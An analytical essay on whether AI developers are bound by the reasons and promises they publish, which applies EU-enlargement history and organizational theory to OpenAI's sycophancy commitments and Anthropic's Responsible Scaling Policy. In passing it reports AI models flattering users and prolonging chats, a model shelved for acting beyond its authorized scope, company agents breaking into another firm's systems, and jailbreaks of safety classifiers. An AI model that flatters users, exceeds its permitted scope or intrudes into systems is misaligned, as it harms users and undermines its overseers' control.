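Schimmelfennig gives reasons to doubt several other explanations for enlargement. Its supporters might have paid off its opponents, but negotiations opened before anyone could calculate who would gain or lose from the necessary reforms. Germany might have threatened to go ahead without the others, but well over half its trade was with EU partners and only 9% with the region. The applicants might have warned that they would collapse into disorder if the EU rejected them, but they had no wish to ruin themselves, and the EU put unstable countries last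 in line.

A more generous explanation is that the members sincerely wanted to include countries that shared their values. This fits the choice of the five quite well, since Freedom House, which grades countries on freedom, gave all of them its best rating for political rights. Lithuania had the same rating but missed the first group, and the Commission cited its weaker economy. But shared values don't explain why the members had spent years protecting their steel and beef producers from these countries' exports.

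The study's main weakness is that it relies on governments' silence as its key evidence. Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he can't directly show that concern for credibility caused the decision. Governments may have kept quiet because accession seemed too distant to be worth arguing about, and he agrees that this distance made the early commitments easier. Still, all ten associated countries had joined by 2007, so the commitment lasted well beyond the stage when it was easy.

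People still use the tactic. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?*, published by Leiden Security and Global Affairs, describes how Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appealed to European values when his country's application to join the EU met obstacles.

EU governments had to deal with one another for decades and valued their standing in the group, but AI developers don't belong to a comparable group. The people whose good opinion a developer most needs are probably its employees, large customers and regulators, and they may care about very different things.

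### Talk that companies can't yet live up to

The communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen introduced the term "aspirational talk" for statements in which an organization describes itself as better than its current practice. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), on corporate social responsibility (CSR), they argue that such gaps between words and conduct can prompt improvement. For example, a developer might say "Our models put users' long-term interests first" while measuring mainly whether people come back the next day. An engineer there could quote that sentence when she asks for time to build a better measure.

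Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, build on speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, but its effect depends on how listeners respond. The philosopher John Searle regarded a promise as defective if the speaker doesn't mean it. Christensen and colleagues don't apply this condition to organizations. In their view, a spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish and doesn't determine whether a statement has its effect.

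They also argue that audiences may treat a vague slogan as a promise. When the oil company BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", critics parodied it and pressed the company harder to phase out fossil fuels. The example doesn't show that BP extracted any less oil as a result. The articles are conceptual, so they make it plausible that talk leads to action but don't measure how often it does.

Aspirational talk can also backfire inside a company. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes managers who mainly persuade themselves with their rhetoric. Employees examine it, notice the contradictions, and disengage if the managers keep repeating it. Some of the people best placed to hold the company to its word would then be less likely to do so.

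### When words replace action

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a classic reason to doubt that public principles have much effect. Organizations adopt the formal structures their society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and resources. They separate these structures from daily work to keep them from interfering with it, which sociologists call decoupling. They also relax the internal controls that might expose the difference.

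A developer could follow this pattern by creating a safety board with an impressive charter and then letting product teams release what they like. The pattern needn't be deliberate. In April 2025, OpenAI had a published rule against sycophancy but no deployment test for it, so the rule and the release process were separate in practice, regardless of intent.

*Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) argues that organizations facing contradictory demands use hypocrisy to win support. They can meet one demand in what they say and another in what they decide or produce. For example, a developer might send regulators a statement about dependence on chatbots while offering users a chatbot that encourages it.

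Nils Brunsson later made the stronger claim that talk in one direction compensates for action in the opposite direction. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) illustrates this with his example of a council for gender equality. Creating the council reassures everyone that someone is dealing with the problem, so the organization can postpone doing anything about it. If published reasons usually work this way, a developer gains more freedom to let its models flatter users by condemning flattery.

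Christensen and colleagues agree that this happens but reject it as a general rule, because talk can lead to action over a longer period. The EU case supports both sides. For the first few years, members made warm declarations while blocking imports, as Brunsson would predict. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, complained about leaders who made moving speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday. The declarations began to constrain members only because the applicants wanted membership badly and kept bringing them up. Lonely users of a flattering chatbot are much less organized than those applicants, and some of them like the flattery.

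A developer can also avoid being bound by giving a reason that excludes nothing. "We want to improve your experience" would justify making a model warmer or colder. Even a fairly specific reason can leave the developer free if an equally respectable reason is always available for the opposite change. For example, the developer might shorten answers this year because users prefer speed and lengthen them next year because users prefer detail, and both claims could be true.

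### When is it worth keeping to a reason?

A simple calculation shows when a published reason would deter a purely self-interested developer. Let G be what the company gains by acting against the reason, p the chance that outsiders detect this, and L the penalty if they do, such as lost customers or a harsher regulator. The company keeps to its reason if:

p × L > G

A company might gain $5 million by departing from its stated reason but face a $20 million penalty if caught. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is $4 million, which is less than the gain, so the company departs from its reason. If the chance is 30%, the expected penalty is $6 million, so the company keeps to it. The dividing line is 25%. The calculation is the same whether or not the company believed the reason when it published it.

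The formula overstates the effect of the published reason, because users may penalize a flattering model whether or not its developer once condemned flattery. Suppose they would have imposed a penalty of 12 anyway, and the broken commitment raises it to 20. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty rises from 3.6 to 6, and the published reason changes the decision. If the penalty would have been 18 anyway, the expected penalty without the published reason would have been 5.4, already enough to make the company behave well.

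Detection requires someone to notice the change and the audience to agree that it contradicts the stated reason. If the chances of these are 60% and 50%, the overall chance of detection is 30%, which is enough to deter the company. If the reason is so vague that the audience would see a contradiction only 20% of the time, the overall chance falls to 12%, which is too low to deter it. Vague wording can therefore be very useful to a company that expects to change course.

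The size of outside tests matters for the same reason. If an update raises flattery from 10% of answers to 15%, a test with 100 prompts per version has about a 19% chance of detecting the rise, and a test with 200 has about a 33% chance. In this example, only the larger test would deter the developer, assuming that the developer knows someone will run it and that everyone accepts a positive result.

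### What sincerity adds

A developer that meant what it said has another reason to keep its word. Its staff would feel that they were doing something wrong, and some might resign. If we treat this as an extra cost of 2, the results change as follows:

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Developer that never meant it | Developer that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Departs | Departs (cost of 2) |
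| 20% | 4 | Departs | Keeps to its reason (cost of 6) |
| 30% | 6 | Keeps to its reason | Keeps to its reason (cost of 8) |

Sincerity makes a difference at 20%, where outside pressure is almost enough by itself. When nobody is watching, a developer would resist a gain of 5 only if its own conviction counted for more than 5, so a mild conviction isn't enough. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that a sincere company will behave well in private. A chat that only the user and the company can see is close to the unwatched case, especially if the update affects a small group that no tester has thought to simulate.

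Sincerity also matters in cases that the published reason doesn't cover. A developer that truly worries about flattery will probably check for it in a new voice product without being asked. One that only wants to appear worried has no reason to check until critics do, and it may prefer not to know. Fear of exposure gives an insincere company a motive to hide a change that contradicts its stated reason, as well as a motive to avoid it, and hiding the change can cost less than giving up the gain.

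A company can sincerely change its mind. The executives who worried about models flattering users may leave, and their successors may decide the concern was exaggerated. A sincere statement is therefore only modest evidence of what the company will believe a year later, but if the statement is public, critics can still cite it after the people who made it have left.

### Is it still wrong to give an insincere reason?

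If false reasons can improve conduct, does sincerity matter? Legal scholars have debated a similar question about judges. In "Judicial Sincerity" (2008), Micah Schwartzman argues that judges have a duty to be sincere because their power over people is legitimate only if they believe the justifications they offer. In "Sincerity and Reason-Giving" (2010), Mathilde Cohen considers when legal decision-makers may lie and is more willing to allow exceptions.

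Allowing insincere reasons has some benefits. A false reason still gives critics a general standard they can quote later. Groups also often have to publish a justification that few of their members fully accept, because it is the only one enough of them can tolerate. Requiring every signatory to believe every sentence might lead to shorter, emptier explanations that commit the group to less.

But a false reason can do harm even if it binds the developer. The developer that withdrew its update for fear of lawsuits and said it wanted to protect users might never release another flattering model. Legislators might still conclude that developers correct such faults voluntarily, and weaken the liability rules that actually prompted the withdrawal. Users might also trust the company on other matters where it faces no legal risk to keep it honest.

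Schwartzman's argument from legitimate power applies less directly to developers than to judges, because a developer can't imprison anyone and users can switch to another chatbot. But the ordinary objection to deceiving people applies just as well to developers, and perhaps more strongly when a company asks for people's trust in the same announcement that gives the insincere reason.

The company may not have needed to lie about its motive. If it believed that withdrawing the update would protect users, it could have said only that. Critics could have used that statement against it later almost as effectively, so the company can't easily defend the lie by claiming that it had to lie to bind itself.

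### When a reason is likely to bind

How much a stated reason binds a developer depends largely on its wording. "We removed this update because it agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the previous version, and we won't release another that does" names a behavior that outsiders can measure and a version to compare it with. "We're always working to make our models more helpful" gives them nothing to test. A developer can weaken even the first commitment by replacing the test, or by withdrawing the old version so that nobody can repeat the comparison. This is harder to do if outside researchers already have the prompts and a record of the earlier answers.

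Someone also has to care enough to keep checking. Central European governments spent years quoting the Community's words because membership was worth so much to them. For a chatbot, this could be a regulator with the power to request records, or a large customer that wrote the developer's statement into its contract. Employees may notice a contradiction sooner than either, but they need to be able to raise it without losing their jobs. A newspaper article about hypocrisy is a weaker penalty, particularly if users can't switch to a chatbot that flatters people less.

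Finally, the developer's incentive to depart from its published reason can grow. If the penalty is 20 and the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is 6, so the developer will keep to its reason as long as it would gain less than 6 by departing from it. If a competitor then releases a very popular, very agreeable chatbot and the gain from copying it rises to 8, the expected penalty is no longer enough to deter the developer, even though outsiders are checking as carefully as before. They would have to raise the chance of detection above 40% or increase the penalty to deter it again.

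## Have developers kept to the reasons and promises they published?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published promises that outsiders can compare with what the companies did later. At the end of its May 2025 postmortem on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed six changes it would make to how it tests and announces models. Anthropic has published its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and has given reasons for its revisions. That policy governs how the company develops potentially dangerous models. It has little to do with a chatbot's personality, but its record is unusually long.

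Outsiders need to ask separately whether a company did what it promised, whether it did so because of the promise, and whether breaking the promise had consequences for the company. A developer that promises better tests might have built them anyway because customers wanted them. A promise can also influence a company for years even if the company would face few consequences for breaking it.

### OpenAI's six commitments

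| What OpenAI promised in May 2025 | Later evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but no published evidence ties this to the promise | One consistent case |
| Offer opt-in "alpha" tests in some cases | The model release notes mention none through August 2026 | Can't be checked |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Launch decisions remain private | Can't be checked |
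| Improve evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI reports new evaluations but not how it changed its A/B tests | Partly kept |
| Better evaluate models against the Model Spec | The release notes describe revisions to the text but give no compliance scores | Can't be checked from the notes |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | OpenAI announced many small updates, some of them late, and rarely listed limitations | Partly broken |

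Much of this pattern comes from the wording. OpenAI planned alpha tests only "in some cases", so it could launch a given model without one and still keep its word. On the Model Spec, it said it was "working to improve our confidence" in areas its evaluations didn't yet cover, but it didn't define when that work would be done. The first and last promises are firmer because they apply to every launch or update.

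### Announcing subtle updates

OpenAI admitted in the postmortem that it hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations.

At first, OpenAI did well at disclosing changes and limitations. On May 12, 2025, it logged a change to GPT-4o's instructions that only made the model more likely to use its image tool when someone asked for a picture. In June it warned that an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode could reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling ads, gibberish or background music. Three days later it listed the features that a new model, o3-pro, didn't support.

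The first apparent lapse came the same month. On June 6 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had deployed it less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. The model release notes have no entry for the deployment, so anyone who relied on them learned of the update only when OpenAI reversed it.

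OpenAI was also slow to log its cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time. It made the cut on January 10, 2026, but the log entry is dated February 4. OpenAI couldn't have announced the accidental part of the cut before it noticed the mistake, but the rest was deliberate. It made a further small reduction on February 3 and logged it the next day.

OpenAI has done worse at keeping its promise to explain limitations. Between January and May 2026, it changed the tone or style of its Instant models, which answer without long reasoning, five times. The entries for these changes all describe improvements, and none lists a known limitation in how the model behaves, although one mentions the loss of an editing tool. On March 3, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversations. Thirteen days later, it updated the model again to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never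 believe…". Teasers encourage people to keep chatting, and the Model Behavior team had listed eagerness to prolong conversations among the faults of the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't say whether reducing dead ends had made the teasers more common, or whether it had known about them on March 3.

OpenAI also announces changes outside its model release notes, so a missing entry doesn't prove it said nothing. In August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was cold, Altman posted on X that the company was working on a warmer personality that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Beebom's *OpenAI to Improve ChatGPT 5’s Personality After User Backlash*. OpenAI had promised this kind of advance notice, and the release notes have no separate entry for it. The missing limitations are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had promised to include them when it announced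 updates, as it does in these entries. It may have known of no limitations, but that seems unlikely for five updates in a row.

### Blocking a launch

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" in cases like the April 2025 release, where the A/B results looked good but experienced testers were uneasy. Outsiders will rarely see OpenAI keep this promise and are much more likely to see it broken, because a model that never launches usually leaves no public record.

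Outsiders can learn little from the o4-mini withdrawal about whether OpenAI kept its promise to listen to human testers before release. OpenAI acted quickly, but it did so after release and in response to an automated measurement.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case because OpenAI withheld the model over its behavior, as the company had said it would. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

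However, no published evidence links this decision to the 2025 promise. OpenAI had named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as examples of problems that could block a launch. A model that exceeds its authority is arguably unreliable, but a rule that OpenAI added to the Model Spec in September 2025 addresses that fault more directly. It allows a model to act only within a scope that the user has agreed to. OpenAI also had a more urgent reason for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and releasing a model with a related fault would have been risky even if the company had never written the postmortem. To show that the promise influenced the decision, outsiders would need something like a launch review that cited it.

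OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record that GPT-6.1 Terra was rolling out by October 26, so OpenAI did not hold back every model with that version number.

### Better tests and the August 2025 statement

OpenAI's progress on evaluations is easier to see. Several independent studies support the direction of its claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI also worked with mental health professionals to build an evaluation that scores whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognizes urgency and encourages people to seek human help. OpenAI reports that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

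OpenAI has therefore begun to measure problems it had no deployment test for in April 2025. Outsiders can't tell from the figures whether a bad score would stop a launch, or whether the company has changed the A/B tests that helped select the sycophantic model.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" since the sycophantic update. It didn't say whether it had removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal or given it less weight. It also acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three months earlier, OpenAI had told users only that the version it restored was "more balanced".

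The statement mainly explains how OpenAI judges success. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finished what they came to do. It also said it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI disclosed this measure three months before the New York Times reported its role in the April release, though it didn't connect the measure to that release. It also acknowledged its commercial interest, writing that people ChatGPT helps will want to "subscribe for the long haul".

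Outsiders would struggle to show that OpenAI had acted against this statement. Turley's "Code Orange" goal of increasing daily active users by 5% is compatible with it, since someone who visits briefly every day counts as an active user. The statement also doesn't specify which measure takes priority when they conflict. If a flattering version of a model brought more people back but helped fewer of them finish their tasks, OpenAI could release or reject it and cite its published aims either way.

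OpenAI's promises about particular behavior are easier to test. That same day, it introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think them through, and that this change was coming soon. The change followed from the postmortem, where OpenAI had said it needed to treat personal advice "with great care".

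There is some evidence that OpenAI has followed through. In October 2025 it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages emotional reliance on the model and includes examples about relationship advice. OpenAI's newer evaluation also covers everyday conversations about relationships. Outsiders could check what ChatGPT tells people in practice by asking it about breakups and other personal decisions and counting how often it gives a verdict.

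### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic based the first version of its policy, from September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would need a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

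Anthropic also said that if it couldn't provide the safeguards in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

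*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, traces the history of an escape clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation.

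Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Under the procedure quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Anthropic mostly followed the policy in the policy's first year. In October 2024, it disclosed four shortfalls: it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left some standard techniques out of its tests, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. It considered the risk minimal in every case. It also revised the policy to address three of the four, and one revision extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The disclosure is commendable, but the revisions also show that a company can come into compliance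 by changing its own rules.

### The security change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, which is meant to prevent people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covered. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision".

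About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company hadn't determined that the model needed them, but couldn't rule it out.

Critics doubted that the revision was minor. The new exclusion covered employees with access to systems that process model weights, which might include much of the technical staff. Critics also wondered, given the timing, whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard. Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the main danger at this level, which is that a model might help amateurs make weapons. The critics replied that someone might steal a valuable model for another purpose, and that it could then spread widely.

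The account of Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, partly supports both sides. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant that even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, a standard he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets.

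The revision may therefore have resolved a real ambiguity, but it did so in the way that was easier for Anthropic, days before the company had to apply the standard. That is a poor time to change a test, even for good reasons, because outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something about the risk or about its own chances of passing. No published evidence establishes that Anthropic broke the earlier version. The company also published a marked-up copy of the new text, which made the change easy to find.

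### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on February 24, 2026, no longer committed the company to pausing. Anthropic published an assessment of what it had originally hoped the policy would achieve.

| Original purpose | Anthropic's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Push its own staff to build safeguards | Succeeded with ASL-3 |
| Encourage rivals to adopt similar policies | Succeeded in part; OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
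| Use capability thresholds to build agreement about risks | Mostly failed, because test results were too ambiguous |
| Coordinate with governments on the hardest safeguards | Not achieved, because government action was slow |

The last two purposes depended on people outside the company, and Anthropic expected less from a pause because those purposes had failed. The first was still a reason for a strict policy. Anthropic tried to preserve that purpose through a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports.

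But slow government regulation doesn't make a dangerous model safer, so to justify dropping the promise, Anthropic also needed the argument that rivals would build equally dangerous models while it paused, leaving it with less influence over safety. Karnofsky quotes a 2023 post that already discussed this danger and recommended an escape clause. The post was by METR, the organization with which he developed the idea of such policies. Anthropic's reasons changed partly because events fell short of its hopes, and partly because it gave more weight to a problem that people had recognized from the start.

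Karnofsky, by contrast, writes that the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and that the prospects for regulation had looked poor for some time. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required defenses by then without something like a long pause. He also thought the promise distorted the company's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't.

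Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These accounts are compatible and together suggest mixed motives. Karnofsky acknowledges that his explanation differs from the company's and attributes this to people having understood the policy's original goals differently. He believes both explanations are honest. He is also unusually frank about the commercial damage a pause would have caused, which makes it hard to argue that the published reasons were meant to hide it.

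Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic again described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. The change was still a proposal then, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new version only "very recently" before its release. But people who relied on the promise in 2025 couldn't have known that one of the company's main advisers on the policy wanted to abandon it.

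### Did the policy change what Anthropic did?

Anthropic's conduct matched its policy when it activated the ASL-3 protections. The best evidence that the policy caused this conduct is Karnofsky's account of the company's defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons.

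He explains that researchers prioritized classifiers for such requests largely because the policy pressed them to. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure partner companies used them too. Many of these people were busy with other things, and the public goal gave them a common reason to cooperate. Later, when someone suggested changing the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

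Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies, so he has some reason to think well of them. But his account is specific, and he volunteers that the policy may have led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimates in a comment on Karnofsky's post that anyone can jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, though he says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the subject. If he is right, the defenses are not strong, but the policy may still have made Anthropic try much harder to build them.

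Outsiders also can't observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Some other companies introduced similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have introduced its own anyway. But Anthropic thinks its policy encouraged those companies, which makes them a poor comparison.

The promise to pause was never clearly tested, because Anthropic never concluded that it had to pause. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to develop a case explaining how it had mitigated the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one.

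Karnofsky had been working on the revision for a year, so the date alone proves little. He also doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks, as it had promised when it released the previous model. But when a company decides for itself whether a promise applies, the promise can change how it assesses the facts instead of how it acts.

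### Should revisions be judged on their merits?

Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision "on the merits", without strongly presuming that weakening a commitment is wrong. AI changes quickly, so a company can commit to a safeguard that later turns out to do little good. Staff may then follow the letter of the rule, neglect more useful work, and come to resent safety measures in general.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but largely came to accept it. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used the escape clause and been tempted to understate the added risk, or openly dropped the promise and offered more transparency. They prefer the third option because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and because it kept its existing safeguards. But they also think that dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release a model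 with unacceptable risks, and that the new reports still rely heavily on the company's own account of itself.

Some of the harshest critics agree that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which Habryka calls "obviously unworkable". But he and Mowshowitz think Anthropic should be held accountable for making promises that other people relied on. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic in writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

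Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes part of this. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments seem more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected "pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

The critics have the better argument about promises, even if Karnofsky is right about the policy. If a company keeps a promise only when it would have chosen the same course anyway, the promise gives outsiders no extra protection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who questioned Thomas, pointed out that people need to rely on commitments when conditions are unfavorable. In reply to a similar objection, Karnofsky says the revision took a year of hard work, so Anthropic couldn't change the policy at will. That is a real obstacle, but the company's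 own staff and board controlled it.

### What did breaking the promise cost?

Anthropic lost some trust. Several critics said they would no longer treat its commitments as commitments, and Habryka suggested it say that it "intends" to do things rather than that it commits to them. This could hurt a company that often asks people to trust its account of its own safety work. But the critics describe damaged credibility and don't identify any customers, contracts or investors that Anthropic lost.

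Anthropic had also benefited from its commitments for years before they had any downside for the company. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it had used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas disputed parts of this but agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. An employee who joined in 2023 because of the promise couldn't take back the years of work they had given the company by 2026.

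Strong reactions can also discourage other companies from making clear promises. A reader of Mowshowitz's article complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI for caring less about safety. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would react to later changes. Critics who want specific promises therefore have a reason to criticize vague ones at least as harshly as broken ones.

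Anthropic's new goals are easier to meet and change. By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had achieved two of them, one of which was only to launch some ambitious research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, a statement any developer could make.

The reason Anthropic gave for dropping the promise, that one company can't keep the risks low alone, may prove more demanding. Williams and Freund point out that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone, and they thought its efforts so far had fallen short. Critics can therefore use this reason to judge Anthropic's lobbying.
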